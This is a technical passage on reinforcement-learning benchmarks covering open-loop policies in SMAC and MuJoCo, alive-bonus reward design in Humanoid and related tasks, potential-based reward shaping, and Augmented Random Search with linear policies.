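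Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, tested how much agents need their observations to succeed on the maps. They trained open-loop policies, whose only inputs were the agent's identity and the time step, so the policies had no information about the positions or health of allies and enemies. They compared these with policies that received the usual observations plus the time step. They used two leading training methods, MAPPO and QMIX, but trained open-loop QMIX only on the maps that open-loop MAPPO had not completely solved.

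During training, both methods also had access to the full state of the battle, which they used to judge how well the agents were doing. The policies themselves could not use that information when choosing actions. The results fall into four groups:

| Result of the open-loop policies | Maps |
|---|---|
| As good as policies with observations | bane_vs_bane, 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z |
| High win rates, but well below policies with observations | 8m_vs_9m, 27m_vs_30m |
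| Good results with QMIX, where MAPPO had not solved the map | 2c_vs_64zg, MMM2 |
| No good policy with either method | 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor, 6h_vs_8z, 5m_vs_6m |

Most maps are named after their units. On 3s5z, for example, three stalkers and five zealots fight an identical team, and on 8m_vs_9m eight marines fight nine. On the corridor map, six zealots have to block a narrow passage to hold off twenty-four smaller creatures. The open-loop policies did as well as the others on some maps with large battles, so the number of units is not a good guide to how much a team needs to observe.

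As with the Brute in Freeway, a good list of actions may exist for the last four maps even though training didn't find one. Success on the other maps is stronger evidence than these failures, because it shows that a policy can win without the usual observations.

These open-loop policies still received some information about the current state. At each step, SMAC gives each agent a list of the actions it can take, and attacking an enemy is on the list only if that enemy is in range. Ellis and colleagues gave the open-loop policies this list too. A policy that always ranks attacking a certain enemy first and moving forward second will start shooting when that enemy comes into range, although its ranking never changes. From a related experiment, Ellis and colleagues concluded that the list encourages agents to put a lot of weight on attacks, because the environment blocks impossible ones. The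 results therefore show that the time step, the agent's identity and the list of possible actions are enough to succeed on many maps. How well the policies would do without the list is less clear.

Ellis and colleagues also examined QMIX when it was trained with access to its observations. QMIX estimates how much reward will follow the team's actions. They trained a second network to reproduce these estimates with all information about the units blanked out. The second network's typical error was 5 to 10% of the average estimate for most of a battle and about 15% at its worst. They take this as further evidence that the maps do not require much observation.

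This second test is weaker than the first. In a battle that runs much the same way each time, the expected remaining reward falls fairly steadily as the team collects it, so the time step predicts most of the estimate. Choosing a good action depends on the differences between the actions' estimates, which may be smaller than 10% of the average, so a network could have a low overall error and still pick bad actions.

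Their new version of the benchmark, SMACv2, changes the battle from one episode to the next. It picks each unit's type at random from three types and randomizes the starting positions. On some maps, the enemy's positions mirror those of the agents' team. On others, the team starts in the middle with enemies along the four diagonals. SMACv2 also gives units sight and attack ranges close to those in the real game, whereas SMAC used the same ranges for all units.

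On SMACv2, the open-loop policy failed to learn a good strategy on any map. QMIX and MAPPO, which used observations, won roughly half their battles between equal-sized teams but very few when 20 units faced 23. Randomizing only the start was enough to make the open-loop policy fail here but not in Atari, probably because SMACv2 has more possible starts. Five units of three possible types give 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and their positions can vary continuously. A policy couldn't store a separate action sequence for every start, and without observations it couldn't select the right one anyway.

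### Walking to a fixed rhythm

*An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues, 2023) reports respectable scores for policies without observations on all five MuJoCo locomotion tasks it tried. This is surprising because you would expect a one-legged robot that hops without sensing its own position to soon fall over.

Their policy gives each joint a target angle that swings back and forth like a pendulum. For joint i at time t, the target is

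qᵢ(t) = aᵢ · sin(θᵢ(t) + φᵢ) + bᵢ.

Here aᵢ sets how far the joint swings and bᵢ the angle around which it swings. The phase θᵢ grows at the rate ω_swing while the sine is positive and at the rate ω_stance otherwise, so a leg can move forward faster than it pushes back. All joints share these two rates, and the shift φᵢ determines whether a joint runs ahead of or behind the others. The formula contains no sensor readings, so one could compute every target before the episode begins.

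A proportional-derivative (PD) controller then turns the target angles into torques:

torque = k_p · (target angle − actual angle) − k_d · (angular velocity).

The controller measures the joint's angle and velocity to pull the joint towards its target and brake its motion, so the robot as a whole still uses feedback. Raffin and colleagues count the controller as part of the environment because real robots usually accept target positions as commands. In the standard MuJoCo tasks, however, actions are torques, so the oscillators relied on a component that the tasks do not normally include. The resulting torques looked periodic, and Raffin and colleagues suggest that additional oscillators could replace the controller, but they left this for later work.

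The method needs very few parameters. In the Swimmer task, a chain of three links moves through a fluid, and the search has to find only the two rates and one phase shift because the amplitudes and offsets are fixed. Averaged over the tasks, the oscillators have 7 times fewer parameters than a linear policy. They have 800 times fewer than a network trained with PPO and 27,000 times fewer than one trained with SAC, two widely used deep reinforcement-learning algorithms.

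Raffin and colleagues searched for good values with CMA-ES, an optimizer that uses only the returns of complete episodes. It draws 30 sets of parameters at random, runs the robot with each, and then shifts and reshapes the distribution it draws from to favour sets like those that scored best. On the Half-Cheetah task, one million simulation steps took two minutes on an ordinary processor, compared with 80 minutes for SAC.

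The next table compares the oscillators with SAC, PPO, the older deep learning algorithm DDPG, and ARS, which is Mania and colleagues' random search over linear policies. Each score is an average over 10 training runs of one million steps. The last column shows the oscillators' scores with three million steps.

| Task | SAC | PPO | DDPG | ARS | Oscillators | Oscillators, 3× steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
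| Ant | 4,514 | 796 | 265 | 1,241 | 1,235 | 2,130 |
| Half-Cheetah | 10,538 | 1,770 | 11,267 | 2,195 | 2,400 | 4,003 |
| Hopper | 4,039 | 1,817 | 1,240 | 2,538 | 1,241 | 2,056 |
| Swimmer | 240 | 334 | 25 | 267 | 356 | 357 |
| Walker2d | 3,192 | 1,817 | 563 | 444 | 1,508 | 2,500 |

The oscillators beat every other method in Swimmer and scored higher than PPO in Ant and Half-Cheetah. SAC scored far higher than the oscillators in the other four tasks, including more than four times their score in Half-Cheetah. The paper lists the same average and standard error for PPO in Hopper and Walker2d, which may be a copying mistake, so the PPO scores need some caution. In Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, the standard reward also includes a bonus for every step the robot survives, so not all of the points come from moving forward. Half-Cheetah and Swimmer have no such bonus, so their scores are the clearest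 evidence that the oscillators move the robot.

### Broken sensors, pushes and a real robot

Raffin and colleagues then tested the trained policies with random noise added to one sensor reading, or with that reading replaced by zero or a constant value of 5. The oscillators were unaffected because they do not use the reading. SAC's scores fell quickly. ARS and PPO were more robust, but their scores also fell.

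When they trained SAC with noise on that sensor from the beginning, the policy largely ignored the sensor and still did well. The ordinary SAC policy therefore depended on a sensor that wasn't necessary for a good score, which shows that a policy can react strongly to an observation without benefiting from it.

The oscillators performed worse when Raffin and colleagues pushed the robot in a random direction with a force of 5 newtons at 5% of the time steps, or about 50 times per episode. A policy that ignores its sensors cannot detect a push, and Raffin and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot recover from a fall.

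Raffin and colleagues also tested both kinds of policy on a real cat-sized, four-legged robot with springs between its motors and its legs. They trained the policies entirely in simulation, where SAC averaged 0.81 metres per second and the oscillators 0.55. On the real robot, SAC slowed to 0.04 and the oscillators to 0.36. They report that the oscillators' gait was the fastest walking gait recorded for that robot.

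SAC's policy had learned to send rapidly changing commands, which worked in the simulator but made the real robot move jerkily and could have damaged its motors. The oscillators can produce only smooth commands. The comparison left out methods that engineers often use to prepare a policy for a real robot, such as randomly varying the simulation during training or changing the reward to discourage jerky motion, so it provides little evidence of how well SAC could do with them. It does show that a policy can score higher than another in simulation and still perform much worse in reality.

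### How mechanics can replace feedback

Atari memorization works because the same thing happens every time. The oscillators work partly for a different reason, which is that some mechanical systems reduce disturbances by themselves. A simple model shows how. Take a mass on a spring with friction, and push it with a regular rhythm:

x″ + c·x′ + k·x = F · sin(ωt),

where x is the position, c the friction, k the stiffness of the spring and F the strength of the push. Now take two copies that start in different positions but receive the same pushes. If d is the distance between them, subtracting one equation from the other gives

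d″ + c·d′ + k·d = 0.

The pushes cancel, and d follows the equation of a spring that nobody pushes. Friction brings such a spring to rest, so d shrinks to zero. Both copies end up in the same rhythm, although nothing measured their positions or corrected the pushes.

The PD controller makes a robot's joint behave in much the same way. Its first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards a moving target, and its second term acts like friction. In Swimmer, the fluid also slows the body, and the robot can't fall over. An error in the starting angle therefore fades without any help from the policy. Hopping and walking are harder because a robot that tips too far keeps falling, and the equation above no longer describes its motion. Raffin and colleagues found the success in Hopper and Walker2d more surprising than the one in Swimmer.

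The built-in rhythm also helps these policies succeed. A search over arbitrary lists of torques would have to find a repeating motion, whereas every policy in this search repeats from the start. Raffin and colleagues removed parts of the formula to see which ones mattered. Removing the phase shifts, which made both joints move together, lowered the Swimmer score from 356 to −82. Using a single rate for both halves of the cycle lowered the Hopper score from 1,241 to 986 but did not lower the scores in Swimmer or Half-Cheetah. People chose a sine wave for each joint before any training began, and that choice supplies much of what the policy needs to swim. The search only had to find the rates and the delay between the two waves.

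### Does it matter that a search found the sequence?

None of these policies is trivial. The Brute played for 50 million frames, and CMA-ES tested gaits over many thousands of steps before it settled on a good one. A random list of joystick movements or a random set of oscillators would do much worse. The high scores therefore support claim (a), that training raised the return.

A score earned without disturbances cannot support claim (b), that the policy and environment together reach the rewarded outcome despite disturbances. The Brute's sequences failed with even a little noise. The oscillator case is less clear, because the body, controller and rhythm can absorb some disturbances. Within those limits, the whole system may meet Flint's definition of an optimizing system, with a steady gait as its target. But the springs, friction and joint controller make the robot recover, while the oscillators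 keep sending the same joint targets whatever happens to it.

The objection doesn't support claim (c), that the policy itself searches for good actions. The search took place during training, in the Brute's tree or in CMA-ES. It produced a list of actions or a few numbers in a sine formula, and neither compares alternatives when it runs. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, there was a base optimizer but no mesa-optimizer. Every trained network is also the product of a search, so a policy's origin in optimization can't show that the policy itself optimizes.

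Agents can still use their observations in games where an open-loop policy could succeed. In Asterix without noise, DQN scored only half as much as the Brute. With sticky actions, it scored ten times as much as the Brute, which it could not have done by replaying one fixed game. The agent with the higher ordinary score was therefore less able to cope with a small disturbance.

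## Why can a walking robot score well by standing still?

The oscillators earned some of their points in Ant, Hopper and Walker2d from a bonus for every step on which the robot stayed up. The humanoid task has the same kind of bonus, which is so large that a robot can score about 5,000 points without going anywhere.

### How the humanoid earns points

In the current version of the task, Humanoid-v5, the reward at each time step is

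reward = 5 + 1.25 · v − 0.1 · ‖a‖² − contact penalty,

where v is the forward speed in metres per second and ‖a‖² is the sum of the squares of the 17 torques. The constant 5 is the alive bonus. The older Gym documentation uses that name, Mania and colleagues say "survival bonus", and the Farama Foundation now says "healthy reward". The robot stops earning it when its torso leaves the permitted range of heights, because the episode then terminates.

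A time step lasts 0.015 seconds, so each metre forward earns the robot 1.25 / 0.015 ≈ 83 points, however fast it moves. The bonus for a full episode of 1,000 steps is 5,000 points, as much as the robot would earn by travelling 60 metres. To cover that distance in the episode's 15 seconds, it would have to average 4 metres per second.

A standing robot loses few points for the torque it uses. Each torque lies between −0.4 and 0.4, so even a robot that used every joint at full strength would lose only 0.1 × 17 × 0.4² = 0.272 points per step, or 272 per episode. A robot that only keeps its balance presumably loses much less. Mania and colleagues point out that in Humanoid-v1, a humanoid that falls forward at the end can score more than 5,000, because the fall counts as forward movement. At the current reward rate for forward movement, moving its centre of mass half a metre would add about 42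 points.

### Which scores counted as success?

Researchers often compare methods by the number of episodes each needs to reach a certain score. For the humanoid, Gu and colleagues used a threshold of 2,500, and Rajeswaran and colleagues used 5,280. Mania and colleagues considered neither score meaningful for locomotion and chose 6,000, which Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI had also used.

A humanoid passes the lowest threshold if it stands for 500 steps, or 7.5 seconds, even if it then falls over. To score 5,280, it has to stay up for the whole episode and, at the current reward rate for forward movement, move forward about 3.4 metres. To score 6,000, it has to cover about 12 metres, averaging 0.8 metres per second. These distances ignore the penalties, which would raise them slightly.

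The threshold of 6,000 therefore rules out standing still, but it is undemanding. In his blog series *An Outsider's Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, Recht, one of the paper's authors, shows four gaits that reach it and remarks that none looks particularly realistic. His best humanoid scored 11,600, about twice the threshold. Subtracting 5,000 from both scores shows that it earned 6.6 times as much from moving forward as a robot that just reaches the threshold.

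### When is it better not to walk?

Suppose a humanoid walks at 1 metre per second and has a probability p = 0.001 of falling at each step. These numbers are invented, but they show how the bonus affects the choice between walking and standing. The expected number of steps before the episode ends is

1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … + (1 − p)⁹⁹⁹ = (1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰) / p ≈ 632.

The walking robot earns 1.25 points per step for its speed and 5 for staying up, so its expected return is 632 × 6.25 ≈ 3,950 points, ignoring the small penalties. A robot that stands still gets 5,000. Without the bonus for staying up, the walking robot would get 632 × 1.25 ≈ 790 points and the standing robot would get zero.

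Walking at this speed beats standing only if the robot lasts more than 5,000 / 6.25 = 800 steps on average. That requires a fall probability below about 0.00046 per step, or one fall in 2,150 steps. At that rate, the robot walks for 32 seconds between falls on average, more than twice the length of an episode. A robot running at 4 metres per second can fall more often, up to about once in 630 steps, and still beat standing.

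Whether standing still scores better also depends on the size of the bonus. For the walker that falls once in 1,000 steps, walking would score higher with any bonus below about 2.1 points per step. With a bonus of 1, walking would earn about 1,420 points on average, compared with 1,000 for standing.

### The bonus as a penalty for falling

One might expect the bonus to make no difference, since adding the same number to the value of every option does not change which option is best. But the robot gets this constant at every step, and some policies last for more steps than others. A policy that survives for T of H possible steps collects a total bonus of

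c·T = c·H − c·(H − T),

where c is the bonus per step. The first term, c·H, is the same for every policy. The second is a penalty of c points for each step that the robot misses by falling early. A humanoid that falls after 200 steps therefore misses 800 payments, or 4,000 points.

Learning algorithms usually work with a discounted return, in which a reward t steps in the future counts only γᵗ times its value, for some number γ slightly below 1. Leaving aside the time limit, the discounted bonuses up to a fall after T steps add up to

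c + γc + γ²c + … + γᵀ⁻¹c = c / (1 − γ) − γᵀ · c / (1 − γ).

Again, the first term does not depend on the policy. The second equals the contribution of a single penalty of c / (1 − γ) at time T. For a learner that maximizes the discounted return, giving the robot 5 points for each step it survives is therefore equivalent to giving it no survival reward and penalizing it once when it falls. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, the penalty is 5 / 0.01 = 500 points.

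Even without this penalty, a robot that fell would lose points, because it cannot score for speed while on the ground. For a humanoid that would otherwise keep walking at 1 metre per second, that loss is 1.25 / 0.01 = 125 points. Losing the bonus as well adds 500 points, which makes the total loss five times as large.

The penalty for falling comes from the bonus and the termination rule together. If every episode lasted 1,000 steps and the robot got 5 points at each step even while lying on the ground, every policy would get the same extra 5,000 points, and the bonus would not change their ranking.

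### Extra rewards that leave the ranking unchanged

Adding rewards to guide a learner is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied which additions leave the best policy unchanged. Their answer starts from a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to each state. When the system moves from state s to state s′, the learner receives the extra reward

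F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

To see why this works, write out the discounted sum of the extra rewards over an episode that visits the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, as does the matching term for every later state except the last, so the sum reduces to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is zero in every state where an episode can end, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

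Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the rewards, any change without this form can make a worse policy score best in some environments. They trace several well-known failures of reward shaping to this problem.

The alive bonus almost has the required form. Let the potential be −c / (1 − γ) in every state where the robot is up, and zero once it has fallen. As long as the robot stays up, the extra reward at each step is

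−γ·c / (1 − γ) + c / (1 − γ) = c,

which is exactly the alive bonus. On the step where the robot falls, however, the formula gives 0 + c / (1 − γ), or 500 points for the humanoid with γ = 0.99. Potential-based shaping would thus pay the robot a lump sum for falling, equal to all the future bonuses it gives up. The actual task omits this payment, and the omission is the fine derived above.

Rewarding a fall with 500 points makes no sense if the aim is to discourage falls. The calculation shows that no alive bonus can both discourage falling and leave the ranking of policies unchanged. A designer who adds such a bonus changes the task and has to decide how many metres of progress should offset a fall.

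Teaching slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar problem with a bicycle. The rider gets one reward for reaching a distant goal and another for keeping its balance. If turning towards the goal is risky, the best policy may be to ride in circles and collect the balancing rewards.

### How a search gets stuck on standing

When Mania and colleagues used the standard reward, their random search over linear policies found some that made the simulated robots stand still for 1,000 steps. They describe these policies as likely local optima. A local optimum is a policy that scores better than all slight variations of itself, although a very different policy may score higher.

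Standing still could be such an optimum for a humanoid. Suppose a small change to the policy makes the robot lean forward, take a few steps and fall halfway through the episode. It loses 2,500 points by falling, and would have had to cover 30 metres to make up for them. Some walking policies score more than twice as much as standing, but the search would first have to get through many clumsy ones that score much less.

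A humanoid that shuffles forward 10 centimetres without falling scores about 8 points more than one that stands still. A long search might improve the policy through many such small gains. But the search weights each random change to the policy by how much it changes the return. A change that causes a fall may lower the return by thousands of points, so avoiding falls probably affects the search far more than gaining 8 points does.

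Mania and colleagues solved the problem by subtracting the bonus from the rewards during training, then evaluating the finished policies with the standard reward, which includes it. Without the bonus, early attempts at walking score higher than standing still. A humanoid that walks at 1 metre per second and falls after 50 steps earns about 62 points from its movement, while a standing one earns nothing. With the bonus, the same attempt would earn about 312 points, compared with 5,000 for standing still. Falling still limits the score during training, because the robot cannot earn points for speed afterward.

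The training reward and the final score thus measure different things. Ng and colleagues' result implies that the best policy for one may not be the best for the other. The change worked well here because a humanoid that walks quickly without falling scores well on both. The change improves the search for a policy, but it doesn't improve the benchmark, because a standing humanoid still scores 5,000 in the evaluation.

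### Is there a good reason for the bonus?

Mania and colleagues suggest that the bonus was probably there to help train stochastic policies, which choose each action partly at random. This randomness keeps the robot moving slightly, so it cannot stand perfectly still and may discover steps by accident. Mania and colleagues trained deterministic policies, which always choose the same action for the same observation, so the robot could stand still for the whole episode.

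The bonus also gives an untrained policy something to learn from. A humanoid has to balance before it can walk, and with the bonus it scores higher for every timestep it stays up, even if it has not moved forward. Without the bonus, staying up could lower its score. If each torque is drawn uniformly at random from the permitted range, the torque penalty averages about 0.09 points per timestep, so a robot that made no forward progress would do better by ending the episode quickly.

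And avoiding falls is part of the task. The next table compares four imaginary humanoids, again ignoring the small penalties.

| Humanoid | Speed (m/s) | Probability of a fall per step | Expected steps | Return with bonus | Return without bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Walks slowly and never falls | 0.5 | 0 | 1,000 | 5,625 | 625 |
| Walks and sometimes falls | 1 | 0.001 | 632 | 3,952 | 790 |
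| Runs and usually falls within seconds | 3 | 0.005 | 199 | 1,738 | 745 |

Without the bonus, the reckless runner scores higher than the slow walker, even though the runner falls after 3 seconds on average. The bonus puts the slow walker far ahead of the runner, which is better if the goal is a robot that stays upright. But it also puts the standing robot ahead of both the runner and the faster walker.

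These arguments justify some alive bonus, but they don't explain why the humanoid's is so large. A bonus of 0.3 points per step would already outweigh the largest possible torque penalty. A designer who worries about falls might want a larger one, but the humanoid gets 5 points per step for staying up, four times what it gets for walking at 1 metre per second.

### Standing still on other robots

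The humanoid's bonus is unusually large compared with other robots'. The table lists the humanoid's current defaults alongside those from the Farama Foundation's documentation pages *Ant*, *Hopper* and *Walker2D*. The third column shows the speed at which a robot earns as much from moving as from the bonus.

| Robot | Bonus per step | Speed that earns as much (m/s) | Starting height (m) | The episode continues while |
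|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 5 | 4 | 1.4 | torso height is 1 to 2 m |
| Ant | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | torso height is 0.2 to 1 m |
| Hopper | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | height is above 0.7 m and the torso tilts less than 0.2 radians (11°) |
| Walker2d | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | height is 0.8 to 2 m and the torso tilts less than 1 radian (57°) |

All four tasks last up to 1,000 steps, so standing still earns about 1,000 points in the last three. That is 17% of the 6,000-point target the pages list for Ant and 26% of the 3,800-point target for Hopper. Standing still was worth 95% of the humanoid's old threshold of 5,280. It earns nothing in Half-Cheetah, which has no alive bonus. The reward in the Gym documentation's *Half Cheetah* consists only of a term for speed and a penalty for large actions.

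Standing still is harder for some robot bodies than for others. A hopper has one leg with three joints, and its episode ends if the torso tilts by more than 11 degrees. With no torque at its joints, it will soon buckle or tip over. A humanoid also collapses without torque. If that takes half a second, the episode ends after about 33 steps and the robot scores about 170 points. To score 5,000, the policy has to keep correcting the robot's posture, from a slightly different starting position each episode.

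Training has therefore raised the standing humanoid's return from perhaps a few hundred points to 5,000, which supports claim (a). If the robot also recovers from pushes, a version of claim (b) holds too, but the target is an upright posture instead of the forward motion the designers wanted.

The ant is different because it has four legs and starts upright. Its episode ends early if the torso, which starts at a height of 0.75 metres, drops below 0.2 or rises above 1. An ant that applies no torque probably settles on its legs and stays within this range, so it may be able to stand still by doing nothing. It would then earn the bonus at all 1,000 steps and incur no torque penalty. With the default settings, the contact penalty is at most 0.039 points per step, so the ant would score at least 961.

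Some trained agents have scored less than that. In the comparison by Raffin and colleagues, PPO averaged 796 points in Ant and DDPG averaged 265. Mania and colleagues list approximate scores for an older version of the task, read from another paper's graphs. After 10 million steps of training, DDPG scored about 200 points and TRPO, another deep learning method, scored about zero. If the bonus was the same then, a motionless ant would have beaten both.

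The torque penalty is a likely reason for such low scores. For the ant it is 0.5 · ‖a‖², where a contains eight torques between −1 and 1. If these are drawn uniformly, the penalty averages 0.5 × 8 × 1/3 ≈ 1.33 points per step, which is more than the bonus. A thrashing ant therefore loses points on average, while a motionless one gains almost a full point per step. The rise in DDPG's score from below zero to 200 might look like learning to walk, but it might only show that DDPG was learning to thrash less.

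### What has changed in the current versions

Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* says that these robot models date from around 2012 and are not realistic by the standards of actual robots. It also says that the best training algorithms can now solve even the most complex of these tasks.

Version 5 corrected a mistake in the alive bonus, which robots now receive only on steps when they are healthy. With the default settings, an episode ends at the first unhealthy step, so the correction removes one 5-point bonus when a humanoid falls. The maintainers report that robots learn faster with the corrected rule.

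Other changes affect comparisons between versions. In Humanoid-v4, a bug set the contact penalty to zero, and version 5 restored it. Walker2d's right foot used to have less than half the friction of its left foot, and now both have the higher value. The Farama Foundation recommends version 5 for new work and maintains version 4 so researchers can reproduce older results.

Since version 3, users have also been able to change parts of the reward. In Humanoid-v5, a single argument sets the bonus, so users can train without it and restore it for evaluation, as Mania and colleagues did. The default is still 5 points per step, as in the version they criticized in 2018.

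## How far does random search over linear policies get?

Mania and colleagues removed the alive bonus from the training reward and used random search to find linear policies that make the humanoid walk. They combined ideas from two papers published the year before. One used a form of random search to train neural networks to walk, and the other used a more conventional learning algorithm to train linear policies.

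### Random search with neural networks

Evolution strategies are an old family of search methods that loosely imitate natural selection. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, applied a simple version to simulated robots and Atari games. The algorithm keeps one list θ of network weights. In each round, it draws n random vectors ε₁, …, εₙ, runs an episode with each set of weights θ + σεᵢ, and then updates

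θ ← θ + α · (1 / (nσ)) · Σ Fᵢ·εᵢ,

where Fᵢ is the return of episode i, σ the size of the random changes and α the step size. Changes that brought high returns count for more in the sum.

This raises the return because, on average, it moves θ along the gradient g, the direction in which the return rises fastest. If σ is small, then Fᵢ ≈ F(θ) + σ·(g · εᵢ). The entries of εᵢ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, so F(θ)·εᵢ averages to zero and (g · εᵢ)·εᵢ averages to g. The average update is therefore αg, although the algorithm never computes a gradient and uses only the total return of each episode.

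Evolution strategies matched the scores that TRPO reached after 5 million time steps on six control tasks. They needed only 30% as many steps as TRPO in Swimmer, but almost eight times as many in Walker2d. The work is easy to divide among many computers because each reports only one number per episode. With 1,440 processor cores, Salimans and colleagues trained a humanoid to score 6,000 in 10 minutes, compared with about 11 hours on a single 18-core machine. Some of their humanoids walked sideways or backwards, which never happened with TRPO.

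In some Atari games, randomly changed networks tended to pick the same action whatever was on the screen, so the search could compare only fixed-action policies. Salimans and colleagues fixed this by normalizing the signals inside the networks, which made their actions more sensitive to small changes in the image.

### Linear policies, pushes and unusual starting positions

In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) kept a gradient-based algorithm, the natural policy gradient, but simplified the policy. The algorithm makes successful actions more likely while limiting how much each update can change the policy's behaviour. Their linear policy added a constant term to the matrix's output, plus random noise during training. They also tried a slightly richer policy that passes the observation through a set of random sine functions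 and then applies a matrix to the results.

The table shows the final scores without the noise. The neural-network scores are results for TRPO from the OpenAI Gym website.

| Task | Linear | Sine features | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 366 | 365 | 131 |
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,810 | 3,668 |
| Half-Cheetah | 4,149 | 6,620 | 4,800 |
| Walker2d | 5,234 | 5,867 | 5,594 |
| Ant | 4,607 | 4,816 | 5,007 |
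| Humanoid | 6,440 | 6,849 | 6,482 |

The linear policies scored clearly higher than the networks in Swimmer and 0.5% to 14% lower in the other tasks. Up to 5,000 points of each humanoid score come from the alive bonus, but the scores remain close after subtracting it, at 1,440 for the linear policy and 1,482 for the network.

These policies worked only near the states visited in training. The standard tasks start each episode in almost the same position, and most end the episode when the robot falls. Rajeswaran and colleagues report that the walker walked very well if it started upright and close to its usual gait, but that even small disturbances made it fall, and it could not get up. The swimmer could not turn back after the researchers changed its heading.

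They then redesigned the tasks. In some episodes the walker started lying on the ground, and the swimmer and ant started with random headings. Falling no longer ended an episode. For the hopper and walker, the new reward was

v − 3·(height − desired height)² − 0.1·‖a‖²,

so a robot on the ground had a reason to get up. They also made some robots heavier or weaker, because a strong robot solves most of the tasks easily.

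The researchers tested the trained policies by turning the swimmer up to 90 degrees in either direction, pushing the hopper and walker for half a second, and measuring how far each robot travelled. Training had not included any pushes. Policies trained from varied starting positions did best. The walker's linear policy could get up and move forward in the redesigned task, but its gait was less efficient than the neural network's or that of the best policy with sine features.

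The ordinary walker therefore fails the test for claim (b), that the policy and environment together reach the rewarded outcome despite disturbances. Changing the starting positions and the reward during training improved results on this test much more than replacing the linear policy with a network did.

### Augmented Random Search step by step

Mania and colleagues call their method Augmented Random Search, or ARS. In its full version it works as follows:

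1. Start with a matrix M that contains only zeros.
2. Draw N random matrices δ₁, …, δ_N of the same shape as M. These are the directions in which M could change.
3. For each direction, run one episode with the matrix M + νδₖ and one with M − νδₖ, where ν is a small number. Call the two returns rₖ⁺ and rₖ⁻.
4. Rank the directions by the better of their two returns and keep the best b.
5. Calculate σ_R, the standard deviation of the 2b returns from these directions.
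6. Update the matrix:

M ← M + α / (b·σ_R) · Σ (rₖ⁺ − rₖ⁻)·δₖ,

where the sum runs over the b directions that remain.

7. Update a running mean μ and standard deviation s for each number in the observation, and return to step 2. The policy's action is M · (x − μ)/s, with a separate division for each number.

Suppose there are two directions, and the search keeps both. The first gives returns of 300 and 100, the second 220 and 180. The standard deviation of the four returns is about 72, so M moves by

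α / (2 × 72) · (200·δ₁ + 40·δ₂) ≈ α·(1.39·δ₁ + 0.28·δ₂).

Multiplying every return by ten would not change the step. This matters for the humanoid because once it walks well, a slight change to M can make it fall and lose thousands of points. Mania and colleagues estimate that without the division, the steps after 300 rounds would be a thousand times larger than at the start.

When all returns are nearly equal, the differences between them shrink along with σ_R, and their average size can never exceed 2σ_R. Dividing by a tiny σ_R therefore doesn't move M very far, though a reviewer for NIPS (2018), the conference that accepted the paper, worried that it would. The drawback is that the search still takes a step of ordinary size when the differences are mostly due to chance.

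Normalizing the observation keeps its largest numbers from dominating the choice of action. If one number ranges from 90 to 100 and another from −1 to 1, changing the first number's weight affects the action far more than changing the second's by the same amount. Without normalization, Mania and colleagues could not train a humanoid at all.

The matrices are small. For the hopper, M has 33 entries, because each observation has 11 numbers and each action has 3. A network with two hidden layers of 64 units, the size that Salimans and colleagues used for the robots, would have 5,123 weights for the same inputs and outputs. Normalization adds 22 numbers to the linear policy, but these are averages that the search does not have to find.

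### Episodes to reach a threshold

The next table shows how many episodes each method needed to reach a given score. Basic ARS omits the ranking and the normalization, and full ARS includes both. "Natural gradient" is the linear policy of Rajeswaran and colleagues.

| Task | Threshold | Basic ARS | Full ARS | Natural gradient | TRPO with a network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 325 | 100 | 427 | 1,450 | not reached |
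| Hopper | 3,120 | 89,493 | 1,973 | 13,920 | 10,000 |
| Half-Cheetah | 3,430 | 10,240 | 1,707 | 11,250 | 4,250 |
| Walker2d | 4,390 | 392,000 | 24,000 | 36,840 | 14,250 |
| Ant | 3,580 | 101,066 | 20,800 | 39,240 | 73,500 |
| Humanoid | 6,000 | not reached | 142,600 | about 130,000 | unknown |

Each ARS figure is an average over three training runs with different random seeds, the numbers that determine all the random draws in a run. For each task, Mania and colleagues tried a grid of hyperparameters (settings such as the step size and the number of directions) and reported the combination that needed the fewest episodes. They took the figures for the other methods from earlier papers.

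The thresholds favour linear policies. All but the humanoid's come from Rajeswaran and colleagues, who set each one at 90% of their own linear policy's final score. A linear policy can therefore reach those thresholds, and a network that scores higher still only counts as passing.

With more training, the search went well beyond some of them. The best matrix for Walker2d scored 11,389 and the best for the humanoid scored 11,600, both higher than any scores that Mania and colleagues had found in the literature. ARS took a median of 21 minutes on 48 processors to reach 6,000 points with the humanoid, using about one fifteenth of the processor time that evolution strategies needed.

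In the conference version of the paper, *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht keep these figures but draw more cautious conclusions. They say that ARS performs worse when evaluated more thoroughly, and that linear policies and such a simple search may be too limited for harder tasks.

### A hundred seeds

The more thorough evaluation used 100 new seeds for each task, with the hyperparameters that had worked best on the original three seeds. About 70% of runs succeeded on each task except Walker2d, where only 20% did.

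If each Walker2d run had a 20% chance of success, all three original runs would succeed only 0.8% of the time, so luck is unlikely to explain the earlier result. Mania and colleagues had chosen the hyperparameters based on performance on those three seeds, and the choice probably did not generalize to other seeds.

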